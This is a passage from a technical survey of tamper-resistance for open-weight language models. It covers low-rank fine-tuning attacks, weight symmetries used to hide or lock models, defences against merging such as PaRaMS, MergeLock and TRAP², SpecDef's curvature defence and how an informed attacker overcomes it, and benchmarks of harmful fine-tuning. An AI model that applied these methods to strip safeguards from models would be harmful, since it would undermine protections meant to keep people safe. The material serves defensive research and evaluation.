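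Even in reinforcement learning, the smaller directions of a weight update matter. Ye, Dang and colleagues kept only the top directions of the updates in five trained models, enlarged them, and tested the models on tasks other than mathematics. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on a safety test fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.3% to 71.2%. Most other scores fell by similar amounts. The main exception was a Llama model whose training had included supervised stages and whose safety score rose from 45.2% to 66.1%. An attacker who cares about only one skill can discard far more of an update than one who also wants to preserve the model's other behavior.

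A third explanation is that training within a restricted family finds a different solution rather than approximating the full update. This would explain why truncating a supervised update does damage while training a low-rank edit from scratch on supervised data works well. The studies used different models and data, so the comparison isn't controlled, and truncation with suitable weights might also work better than plain truncation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways even when they reach the same accuracy on the task. LoRA creates prominent new singular directions, which the paper calls intruder dimensions.

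Training also doesn't always use the full capacity of an edit family. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), reinforcement learning with LoRA at ranks of 128 and above concentrated the update's energy in a few directions, and some runs collapsed. Raising the rank did not bring the update closer to the spread-out one that full training produces.

Ye, Dang and colleagues also compared a rank-one LoRA edit with the top direction of a full reinforcement-learning update and reported a similarity near zero. This is weak evidence that the two differ, because the printed formula multiplies the matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result. Even two identical matrices with evenly spread entries would score only about 0.0002 at width 4,096. The edits agreed better in their output directions than in their input directions, which is a more informative result.

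Restricted training can also produce almost the same weights as full training if the restriction is based on the result of a full run. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two models, updating only the parameters that had changed in an earlier full run. The final parameters matched those of the full run for 94.0% of parameters in one model and 90.5% in the other, and all of them matched under a tolerance ten times as wide. An attacker would have to do the full training first to know which parameters to update.

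### Many acceptable targets

Capture measures the distance to one particular target, so the whole projection analysis has a problem when training can reach different solutions. Even two runs of full fine-tuning can end far apart. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B twice on Wikipedia text, with different random seeds and different samples of articles. The average training losses were 2.23 and 2.24, and the updates had nearly the same norm, but their cosine similarity was only 0.08. For two updates of equal norm, the capture of one by the other is twice the cosine minus one, which gives −84% here. In SmolLM2, the similarity was 0.33 and the capture was about −34%.

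The second run failed completely when judged by capture, although it learned its task as well as the first. Some of the difference in capture must come from the different articles. But capture cannot be a reliable test of whether a restricted attacker has succeeded if an unrestricted, equally successful run fails it.

An attacker limited to one family of updates succeeds if that family contains any edit that achieves their goal. For example, suppose an edit is acceptable whenever its top-left entry is 1, and full training produces the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The best rank-one approximation of this matrix keeps only the 3. It captures 90% of the matrix's squared norm, but it is not acceptable because its top-left entry is 0. A rank-one edit with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere is acceptable, even though it captures only 10%.

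A weighted norm can fix this example by giving the other three entries zero weight, but no weighted distance from a single target can describe success when acceptable edits produce different outputs. For example, a mathematics reward accepts any reasoning that ends in the right answer, and two models may reach that answer in different ways.

Under the conditions that link matrix distance to output error, a high capture shows that the attacker can come close to a working edit. The attacker may still succeed when capture is low, because another acceptable edit may lie inside the family. The measured spectra therefore tend to overstate the rank an attacker needs.

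The same objection applies to diagonal edits in a hidden basis. Choi's theorem shows that such edits capture little of a rotated diagonal target. But training diagonal factors in the released basis might still produce the desired behaviour in another way, and Choi's simulations don't test this because they fix the target. A better test would train diagonal edits on the same task in both the original and the rotated model and compare the resulting behaviour.

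### When the target is fixed

The projection results apply in full when the goal is to reproduce one particular matrix. This is the case for someone who has already fine-tuned a model and wants to distribute the known change ΔW in compressed form. If they use a low-rank edit, the long tails that Altaf measured are an obstacle.

An update can also be compressed without reducing its rank. Altaf describes BitDelta, a 2024 method that keeps only the sign of each entry and one scale per matrix, with little loss in performance. If the entries are normally distributed, the best such edit captures 2/π, or 64%, of the target. At width 4,096, the signs need as much storage as a LoRA edit of rank 128 with 16-bit numbers, which has 3% of full rank. In the released Qwen3-0.6B update, four times that share of the directions captured 41%. For updates with spectra like this, a limit on storage is very different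 from a limit on rank.

Capture also becomes more informative as the attacker's requirements grow. Many different edits can add a single new skill, but each ability the attacker wants to preserve, and each additional body of data the model has to learn, rules some of them out. This is consistent with the results of Biderman and colleagues, who found that rank 256 was enough for about a hundred million tokens of instructions but left a clear gap after training on billions of tokens of code and mathematics.

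## Which changes of basis a transformer allows

Choi's model is linear and has no attention heads, so its developer can rotate all the hidden coordinates together. Most such rotations would change a transformer's outputs. A keyed release can use only the changes of basis that preserve the model's function exactly, and these differ between parts of a transformer.

### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer computes

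W₂σ(W₁x + b),

where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and reorders the entries of a vector. The developer can publish PW₁, Pb and W₂Pᵀ. Because σ treats all units alike, it gives the same values in a new order, and Pᵀ restores the old order.

A general rotation does not pass through σ in this way. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn (1, −1) into (0, −√2), which ReLU sets to zero, although it would have kept the 1 in the original vector. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make models easier to compress, finds that the weights therefore cannot fully absorb a rotation of these hidden units.

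Some layers also allow rescaling. With ReLU, the developer can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 and divide its outgoing weights by 5 without changing the layer's output. Many recent language models use SwiGLU layers, which pass one set of hidden units through a nonlinear function and multiply the result by a second set. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that the second set can still be rescaled.

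### Attention heads

Heads allow many more changes. The score between two tokens with hidden states x and y is (W_Qx)ᵀ(W_Ky), where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. For any invertible matrix A, the developer can publish AW_Q and A⁻ᵀW_K instead, because

(AW_Qx)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀW_Ky) = xᵀW_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_Ky = (W_Qx)ᵀ(W_Ky).

A second change replaces the value matrix W_V with BW_V and the output matrix W_O with W_OB⁻¹, for any invertible B. This leaves the product W_OW_V unchanged. The developer can also reorder whole heads.

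*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that standard multi-head attention has no other symmetries, provided the weight matrices have full rank and the inputs can vary the heads' attention freely enough. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* proves the same for generic weights. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Wang and Wang found that valid changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while invalid ones caused large errors.

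For a head of width d, A and B each contain d² free numbers. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each of width 64, therefore has 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 of them. This is consistent with Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million redundant dimensions for a model with 110 million parameters.

The theorem rules out mixing coordinates across heads, and a small example explains why. Suppose one head averages its values v with attention probabilities p, and another averages its values w with probabilities q. The developer replaces v and w with (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, and tries to undo this after the averaging. The first head's output then becomes

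½ Σ(p_j + q_j)v_j + ½ Σ(p_j − q_j)w_j,

which equals the original Σp_jv_j for all values only if p = q, that is, if both heads pay the same attention to every token.

### Rotary encoding and shared heads

Rotary position embeddings, or rotary encoding, rotate queries and keys one pair of coordinates at a time. A rotation R_n, which depends on the distance n between the tokens, then stands between the two factors:

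(W_Qx)ᵀR_n(W_Ky).

With rotary encoding, Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel only if Aᵀ commutes with every rotation R_n. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only matrices that do so are made of 2 by 2 blocks, each rotating and scaling one pair of coordinates. In a head of width 128, this reduces the number of free parameters in A from 16,384 to 128. The value–output change of basis is unaffected because rotary encoding does not act on values.

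Grouped-query attention, another common design, lets several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the query heads in a group must use the same change of basis. For example, if 32 query heads of width 128 share eight value heads, the value–output changes in a layer have 131,072 free parameters instead of 524,288. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that simple rescalings of the query–key and value–output pairs, with one factor per group, remain exact in an architecture with SwiGLU, rotary encoding and grouped-query attention.

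### The residual stream

Each transformer layer reads from the residual stream, the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, and adds its output back. In many models, the residual stream allows a change of basis that must apply to all layers together. Wang and Wang's description of a whole model's symmetry group as a product of separate groups, one per layer, is therefore incomplete for these models.

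The changes of basis a transformer allows depend on how it normalises the residual stream. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation does not change the root mean square, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. The gains scale coordinates differently, but the developer can first multiply them into the next weight matrix. The developer can then rotate the whole stream by R, multiplying every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right and every matrix that writes to it by R on the left. *SliceGPT* (2024) used this symmetry for compression. *ARO* (2026) points out that the token embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must share the same rotation.

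LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), a developer can avoid this by moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Some models also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream. No weight matrix follows these gains to absorb them, so a general rotation would change the model's function.

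### Which edits a hidden basis can hide

The next table combines these symmetries with the average capture for diagonal edits, 2/(d + 2). Its figures are inferred, not measured on real models. They assume that the edit has no uniform part in the affected coordinates and that the change of basis is chosen at random from the kind listed.

| Coordinates that the edit rescales | Changes available to the developer | Average capture of a diagonal attacker |
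|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward hidden units | Reordering, sometimes rescaling | 100% |
| Values in a head of width 128 | Any rotation within the head | 1.5% |
| Keys in the same head, no rotary encoding | Any rotation within the head | 1.5% |
| Keys in the same head, rotary encoding | Separate rotations of 64 pairs | About 75% |
| Residual stream of width 4,096, RMSNorm | One rotation for the whole model | 0.05% |

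In feed-forward layers, a hidden basis does not obstruct a diagonal attacker, who trains one factor per hidden unit. If D is diagonal and P is a permutation matrix, PDPᵀ is also diagonal, with the same entries in a different order. Rescaling the units by a diagonal matrix S leaves the edit unchanged, since SDS⁻¹ = D. The attacker can therefore reach exactly the same functions as the key holder.

With rotary encoding, each pair of key coordinates rotates separately. The average of a pair's two factors rescales both coordinates equally, so no rotation hides it. The difference between the factors keeps, on average, half of its squared norm on the diagonal after a rotation. If the factors vary independently around zero, the averages hold half of the edit's squared norm, so the attacker captures ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of the total.

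IA3, the diagonal method described earlier, rescales keys, values and feed-forward hidden units. In a language model with rotary encoding, only its value factors would be well hidden. The attacker can still strengthen, weaken or switch off a whole head, because scaling all of a head's values by the same factor has the same effect in any basis. The residual-stream rotation gives the most protection, but only for edits to the stream itself, such as retraining the gains of RMSNorm.

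These changes of basis don't hide head-local edits either, since changes within heads keep the edits head-local and reordering the heads only moves their blocks. A head-local attacker therefore captures 100% of the edit, not the 1/H that Choi estimates for mixing across heads. Choi's report advises against arbitrary mixing across heads in real attention layers.

### Defences against model merging

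Two published defences already use these symmetries, but only against model merging, which combines models that different people have fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. In the basic method, task arithmetic, the user subtracts the checkpoint from each model, adds up the differences, multiplies the sum by a coefficient and adds the result to the checkpoint.

Merging models by averaging their weights works only if the models use matching coordinates. For example, flipping the sign of every hidden coordinate in a two-layer linear model BAx changes its matrices to −A and −B but leaves its function unchanged. Averaging the published −A and −B with the original A and B gives two zero matrices, so the merged model outputs zero for every input.

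Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, introduced PaRaMS, which reorders feed-forward units to move the weights as far as possible from the public checkpoint and rescales the coordinates within each attention head by random factors. They tested it on CLIP image classifiers, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Llama 2. When they merged a car-recognition model with a satellite-image model, protecting the car model reduced the merged classifier's accuracy from 70.3% to 0.5% on cars and from 94.2% to 2.1% on satellite images. In Llama 2, protection reduced accuracy after merging from 97.6% to 21.4% on an emotion-classification task. When they merged only LoRA adapters, which allow only the rescaling, accuracy fell less, from 96.1% to 52.7%.

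Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, so its query–key factors preserve the function exactly only if both coordinates of a rotated pair have the same factor. Wei and colleagues describe drawing factors for individual coordinates, so the protected Llama may be only approximately equivalent to the original, although they report the same accuracy with and without protection.

*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeLock, which uses the larger symmetry group of attention. For each head, MergeLock draws two random invertible matrices, one for the query–key path and one for the value–output path. Each is the product of a random matrix, a permutation and a rescaling. Authorised users receive the matrices and can restore the original weights, so MergeLock is in practice a keyed release. The next table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over all pairs of eight image-classification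 tasks. "Alignment" means an attempt to undo the protection before merging, without any data.

| Protection of one of the two models | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy after alignment and merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | n/a |
| PaRaMS | 10.2% | 84.9% |
| MergeLock | 5.7% | 10.9% |

Wang and colleagues report that MergeLock degrades performance by over 95% in most cases and that alignment recovers about 5%. The averages above correspond to a degradation of 93%. On the larger ViT-L/14, accuracy fell by 95%, from 91.6% to 4.4%, and alignment raised it only to 7.0%. Wang and colleagues also say that an attacker can restore up to 95% of the performance of a model protected with PaRaMS.

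The size of these effects depends on how users merge. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) proposes a method that protects a model but slightly lowers its accuracy. In the paper's tests, accuracy after merging fell by 52 points with this method and by 31 points with PaRaMS.

### Recovering the basis from a public checkpoint

PaRaMS and MergeLock protect models fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, and fine-tuning usually changes weights very little. For one CLIP model, Wang and colleagues measured an average Frobenius distance of 0.3 between a layer's fine-tuned query and key weights and those of the checkpoint. The checkpoint is therefore almost a copy of the weights that the defence is meant to hide. PaRaMS increased the distance to 20.1, and MergeLock to 270.3. An attacker can search for the allowed change of basis that brings the published weights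 closest to the checkpoint, as Choi's L2 adversary does.

Fitting a change of basis is usually easy because the weights provide many more equations than there are unknowns. A head of width 64 in a model of width 768 has 49,152 query weights, while its matrix A has only 4,096 entries. A rotation of a residual stream of width 4,096 has about 8.4 million free parameters, but it affects billions of weights. Permutations have no continuous parameters, and standard matching algorithms can find the best one.

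Some properties of the weights also stay the same under every key, which helps to identify corresponding parts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that an orthogonal change of basis on the input side of a matrix W preserves WWᵀ and all of W's singular values. Tran and colleagues match the heads of two models by comparing each head's query-key and value-output matrix products, which changes of basis within the head do not affect.

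Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how PaRaMS works. Accuracy after merging was 84.1% without protection, 7.1% with PaRaMS and 80.3% after the attacker realigned the weights. They then set a random 10% of the weights to zero before release, which reduced the attacker's accuracy to 64.4% but also lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%. The symmetry alone gave almost no protection against this attacker, and the rest came from zeroing weights, which changes the function the model computes.

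MergeLock's better result may partly reflect a weak attack. The alignment used only rotations, whereas MergeLock also stretches the coordinates. A rotation preserves the Frobenius norm, so it cannot bring a matrix with a much larger norm close to the checkpoint. The distance therefore fell only from 270.3 to 237.5. Even so, for one pair of digit-recognition tasks, the attack raised accuracy after merging from 12.9% to 60.8%, compared with 96.1% without protection.

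Tran and colleagues search over all invertible matrices, starting from the best rotation, and also need no data. They applied this to unprotected models in which they had retrained the first attention layer separately. They measured how badly two models match by the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the straight line between their weights exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two models' own losses. Rotations alone reduced the barrier to 10–16% of its original size, and the full search to 7–12%. Testing MergeLock against an attacker who searches the whole symmetry group would be much more informative than the published test.

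Developers can make recovery harder by never publishing a related checkpoint in the original basis. Only those who pretrain their own models can do this, because a model fine-tuned from a public one has a known starting point.

### Training a model to resist merging

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, take a different approach, called TRAP². It has no secret basis. Instead, it trains the update ΔW to work only at full strength. If W₀ is the public checkpoint and s a scaling factor, training minimises

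loss(W₀ + ΔW) − λ × average of w(s) × loss(W₀ + sΔW),

where the average covers values of s away from 1, w(s) = 1/s by default, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The update therefore has a low loss at s = 1 and a high one at other strengths. Merging often rescales updates: averaging N of them multiplies each by 1/N.

On CLIP ViT-B/32, LoRA adapters trained with TRAP² were as accurate on their own as ordinary ones (both 88.1%). When Jang and colleagues merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones by task arithmetic, average accuracy on the protected task was 23.1%, compared with 48.3% without protection and 42.5% for the original checkpoint with no adapter. Across 13 merging procedures, this average ranged from 23.1% to 41.6%, always below the original checkpoint's. They found similar behaviour in ConvNeXt, which has no attention heads, and in an eight-billion-parameter Llama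 3.1 model on mathematics problems.

TRAP² can also protect an adapter published on its own. Symmetry-based defences must also change matching weights in the base model, which is impossible if only the adapter is released. When adapted to this setting, MergeLock reduced the adapter's accuracy to 4–6% before any merging, while PaRaMS left the adapter usable but did not prevent merging. However, TRAP² requires control over training and tuning of λ for each dataset, and it has no key that would make authorised edits easier.

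Some protection survived when the attacker trained the merged model further on relevant examples. Accuracy was then 45.5% with TRAP² and 56.9% without it. But merging had already damaged the model before this training began. Someone who fine-tunes the protected model directly starts at s = 1, where that model's loss is low by design.

### Merging and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning computes gradients at the published weights and updates those weights, so it needs no second model with matching coordinates. Flipping the signs in the linear model makes merging fail completely but leaves fine-tuning exactly as easy as before, because every gradient changes sign together with its weight. Plain gradient descent and Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, therefore follow a mirror image of the original path, and the model computes the same function at every step as the original would have.

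The same holds when a developer reorders feed-forward units, because this only relabels the weights. Rotating or stretching the coordinates can change the path Adam takes, and stretching also changes the path of plain gradient descent. This may raise or lower the compute needed for training, but a low-rank edit with the same effect exists under every key. Accuracy after merging doesn't measure the change in training compute or show whether such an edit exists.

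An attacker who can train a model may not need the protected weights. Wei and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the public checkpoint on the outputs of a model protected by PaRaMS with the added pruning. The copy used ordinary coordinates, and merging it gave 82.3% accuracy, close to the unprotected model's 84.1%. They consider this attack impractical because it takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model and requires suitable data. However, an attacker who plans to fine-tune would need such data anyway.

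## Training steps, data and compute as budgets

Stretching a model's hidden coordinates can make an edit much slower for an attacker to find, though it doesn't make any edit impossible. The slowdown matters when the attacker has limited training steps, data and compute.

### Stretched coordinates

Choi's non-orthogonal setting replaces the secret rotation with any invertible matrix S. The developer publishes A′ = SA and B′ = BS⁻¹, which leaves the outputs unchanged, and an edit D between the two original matrices becomes SDS⁻¹. Choi describes this attacker's budget as combining samples, steps, optimiser, numerical precision and learning rate. In Choi's simulations, training in the released coordinates was much less effective than training in the original ones with the same budget.

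The loss formula for the linear model gives the size of this effect. Suppose the problem starts out well conditioned, with G and Σ both equal to the identity. After the change of basis they are

G′ = (SSᵀ)⁻¹ and Σ′ = SSᵀ.

If S is diagonal with entries s_i, the loss is the sum over all entries of

(s_j²/s_i²) × (M_ij − M*_ij)².

Let κ be the condition number of S, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. The weights s_j²/s_i² then range from 1/κ² to κ², so the loss curves κ⁴ times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest. This ratio, the condition number of the loss, depends only on the singular values of S because rotations do not affect it.

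Plain gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow along the flattest. If S has diagonal entries 10 and 1, then κ = 10, the four weights are 1, 1, 100 and 0.01, and training becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 0.01. Just below that limit, the error in the flattest entry shrinks by 0.02% per step, so halving it takes about 3,500 steps and reducing it to 1% takes about 23,000. In the original coordinates, all four weights are 1, and one step of size 0.5 removes all the error. A condition number of 10 can therefore multiply the number of steps by about 10,000.

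The attacker cannot ignore the flat entry, because it contributes as much to the initial loss as it did in the original coordinates. Its target value is now ten times as large, which exactly offsets the small weight.

The factor of κ⁴ is close to a worst case, and it applies to an edit inserted between the two stretched matrices. If someone trains A′ directly, only B′ comes after the edit, so the condition number grows by a factor of κ², or 100. With well-tuned momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the number of steps grows with the square root of the condition number, so the inserted edit takes about 100 times as many steps. If the original problem is already badly conditioned, κ⁴ is only an upper limit on the increase, and some choices of S would speed training up.

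Preconditioning avoids the extra training steps by rescaling each update according to the curvature. The gradient of the loss is 2G′(M − M*)Σ′. Multiplying it by G′⁻¹ on the left and Σ′⁻¹ on the right leaves 2(M − M*), and subtracting half of that from M gives the target M* in one step. The attacker can do this without the key, by computing G′ from the published B′ and Σ′ from the published model's hidden states. These matrices reveal SSᵀ but not S, and preconditioning needs only SSᵀ. The attacker needs at least as many linearly independent hidden states as the model's width, and enough numerical precision to invert the matrices. Choi lists preconditioning, alongside tuning and extra steps, as a way to recover the edit.

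### Slowing the training of real models

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to deep networks, starting from standard results on gradient descent. If L is the most that the loss's slope can change per unit of weight change, the safe step size is 1/L, and the number of steps that guarantees a nearly flat point grows with L². On a convex loss, the number for the best method that uses only gradients grows with √L. A hundredfold increase in L thus multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by 10,000 in the first case and by 10 in the second. These are worst cases, and a particular attack may need fewer steps.

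Rosati and colleagues settled on raising the curvature to slow an attacker after rejecting two other methods. Trapping training in a bad local minimum is impractical because such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find. Moving the weights far from the attacker's goal has not worked because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks.

A small example shows why large weights increase second derivatives. In the network w₃w₂w₁x, differentiating the output by w₁ and then by w₃ gives w₂x, so multiplying w₂ by 1,000 multiplies this second derivative by 1,000. Rosati and colleagues prove a matrix version for deep networks, in which the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least the product of the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, singular values of the neighbouring factors, and two cosines that measure how well their directions line up.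 If the directions are nearly at right angles, the bound is weak, so a developer may have to enlarge several directions in several layers.

The SpecDef defence multiplies the largest singular values of selected weight matrices by a factor α, then adds linear layers that shrink the same directions so that the model's outputs stay the same. In Choi's terms, S stretches a few directions by α, so its condition number is α. SpecDef has no secret key. It takes under 15 seconds to process ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B.

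The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with SpecDef applied to the top 25 singular values of five randomly chosen layers. In one test, the model had first undergone unlearning, which is training to remove specific knowledge, here of hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues varied the attacker's learning rate and counted the steps until the model either scored above 60% on a test of that knowledge or diverged, meaning that its perplexity doubled. They count divergence as a success for the defence, even though it ruins the model. Every earlier defence they tested failed at some learning rate, but every run against SpecDef with α = 10,000 diverged. Fine-tuning for harmful answers was harder to stop. With α = 10,000, most learning rates still had some runs that did not diverge, and only α = 1,000,000 made every run diverge.

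On GPT-OSS-20B the attacker trained with LoRA and, without protection, needed between 193 and 580 steps to reach the target score, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000, the defence failed. At the lowest learning rate, the average score passed 60% after about 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one run diverged. A multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge. A weak version of the defence can be worse than none because larger singular values also produce larger gradients, which speed up training with adaptive optimisers as long as the steps remain stable.

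SpecDef hardly affects what the model can do. With multipliers from 1,000 to one billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. But it blocks all fine-tuning, including the legitimate kind that many people download open-weight models to do. Rosati and colleagues also found that quantising a protected model destroys its numerical stability, so the defence would obstruct users who want to compress the model. The defence adds layers too, and protecting every layer of a small model raised its size from 360 to 876 million parameters.

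Since preconditioning works well in the linear model, Rosati and colleagues also tested three optimisers that adapt to curvature. Sophia failed in every run at α = 1,000, and AdaHessian failed in every run at α = 10,000. Muon did best. At α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate, it reached the target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the unprotected model, but at α = 100,000 every run diverged. The attacker can calculate the curvature exactly in Choi's linear model, where it is constant, but in a deep network it changes during training and these optimisers only approximate it.

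Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training using compute that grows linearly with model size. The result covers every method that slows training by raising curvature through the weights. Under mild assumptions about the data and the nonlinear functions, they also prove that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so a developer cannot avoid the result by changing another part of the network.

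The resources an attacker needs also grow slowly with the strength of the defence, roughly with the logarithm of α. When Rosati and colleagues protected all layers of the 360-million-parameter model, restoring training required a model about 4 times as large at α = 100,000 and 10 times as large at α = 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An informed attacker can therefore overcome a multiplier that makes ordinary training impossible with less than six times the memory and three times the time per step. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods against accidental damage to safeguards and against attackers with little skill or computing power, but not as security against determined attackers.

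### When LoRA training finds the best edit

LoRA training might settle on a poor edit although a better one of the same rank exists, because the loss is not convex in the two factors U and V, even if it is convex in the edit UVᵀ.

In *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) use a linear approximation to derive a limit on rank, r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. Under the same approximation, if LoRA's rank exceeds this limit, a slightly perturbed version of the loss has no poor local minima. Earlier experiments supported the approximation for many language tasks but not all.

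With a high enough rank, gradient descent can find a low-rank solution that fits the data as well as full fine-tuning does. The rank sufficient for this about doubles when the amount of data quadruples, but training often succeeds at much lower ranks.

In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) drop the linear approximation. They assume that full fine-tuning has a best edit of some rank r*, that LoRA's rank r is at least r*, and that the loss near this edit has curvature between α and β along low-rank directions (this α is unrelated to SpecDef's). If 2α > β, gradient descent can settle only at a best edit. Otherwise there may also be poor edits where it can settle, and the r-th singular value of a poor edit is at least 2α/β times its r*-th. If β is ten times α, for example, a poor edit's weakest direction is at least a fifth as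 strong as its r*-th, so the edit uses its full rank. Poor edits also lie far from the best edit and tend to generalise badly.

Kim and colleagues call this "failing loudly" and argue that it is unlikely in practice because the best solutions are small edits. LoRA starts from an edit of zero, and weight decay, a penalty on large factors, keeps the edit small. Weight decay also helps make the low-rank assumption true. On a text-classification task, the highest rank in the best full edit was 749 without weight decay, 107 with a little, 5 with five times as much, and 1 with the strongest setting.

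In Choi's linear model, the original loss has equal curvature in every direction, so it meets the condition 2α > β. For κ = 10, stretching the coordinates can make β up to 10,000 times as large as α, so the guarantee that relies on this condition no longer applies. Stretching delays the attacker, but without weight decay it creates no poor local minima. Whitening turns the stretched problem into an ordinary low-rank approximation, which has none, and pairs the local minima of the two problems one to one.

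A guarantee about where training ends does not bound how long it takes. Standard convergence results do not apply directly, because the gradient for U contains V as a factor and can grow without limit as V grows. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) gives the first general rate, assuming only that the original loss is smooth and bounded below. After T steps, the smallest gradient so far is at most proportional to 1/log T, which is so slow that halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) improves this to a polynomial rate. It also explains that plain stochastic training, which estimates gradients from small batches, remains difficult to analyse because limited noise in the gradient of the full weights does not imply limited noise in the gradients of the factors. Both rates bound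 only the size of the gradient, which can also be small at poor solutions.

The strongest result about where training ends up is in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, which proves that idealised gradient descent reaches the Eckart–Young best edit if the factors start out aligned with the target's singular directions. An attacker normally does not know these directions. The same paper analyses a loss that depends only on the trace of the difference between edit and target, which is an extreme case of the problem with many acceptable targets. LoRA reaches zero on this loss at every rank, but its solution differs from the one full training finds. At width 64 and rank 1, the average squared distance between the two solutions is 63 times the squared norm of the full solution, so the capture is about −62.

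### How studies limit the attacker

Since the theory gives no usable step counts for transformers, tamper-resistance studies set a budget and measure what an attacker achieves within it.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) limited fine-tuning to 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. They tested eight unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For every method that left the model useful, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the subject the model was meant to forget. A single gradient step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight.

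The exception was TAR, a defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points. But the model had lost much of its fluency, scoring 0.12 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues therefore find its resistance unremarkable.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) limit how much an attacker may damage the model instead of fixing one training recipe. For each of 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, they ran a search of 40 trials and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general benchmark by at most 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the worst case exceeded 0.74 for every model, including five with added defences. The damage limit matters because a broken model can appear harmful without being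 useful to anyone. Without the limit, one model's benchmark accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

Full fine-tuning on harmful data produced an average harmfulness of 0.82 and LoRA produced 0.81, so restricting the attacker to low-rank edits made almost no difference. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where LoRA produced 0.86 at 32 billion parameters and 0.93 at 70 billion.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a deliberately weakened LoRA attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. After tuning, the Booster defence reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen3 model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama 3 model. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above in every case. They note that developers of defences often report resistance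 to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train a model against a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads the model's hidden states on a harmful request and directly generates a low-rank (LoRA) edit meant to make the model comply. The model then learns to answer safely with that edit in place. The model and the hypernetwork take turns training, which avoids simulating a complete fine-tuning run at every step. In a separate phase, the model trains on ordinary tasks without the edit so that it keeps its abilities.

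The AntiDote paper tests its method on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that is 20% harmful. After this fine-tuning, the largest model gave harmful outputs in 9.8% of cases, compared with 44.2% after ordinary safety training. The rate for the smallest model was 5.1%, so protection was somewhat weaker at larger sizes. AntiDote had the lowest harmful output rate of the seven methods compared on nine of the ten models, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

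### Comparing budgets

The studies measure attacker budgets in different units, and a defence can look strong in one and weak in another. The number of steps is the easiest to report, but it depends on the learning rate and optimiser, as SpecDef demonstrates. Steps also take different amounts of compute. An informed attacker on SpecDef needs few steps, but each takes longer on a larger model. The number of examples matters most when data is scarce. A low rank saves memory and storage but much less computation, because LoRA still has to run the whole model forwards and backwards at each step.

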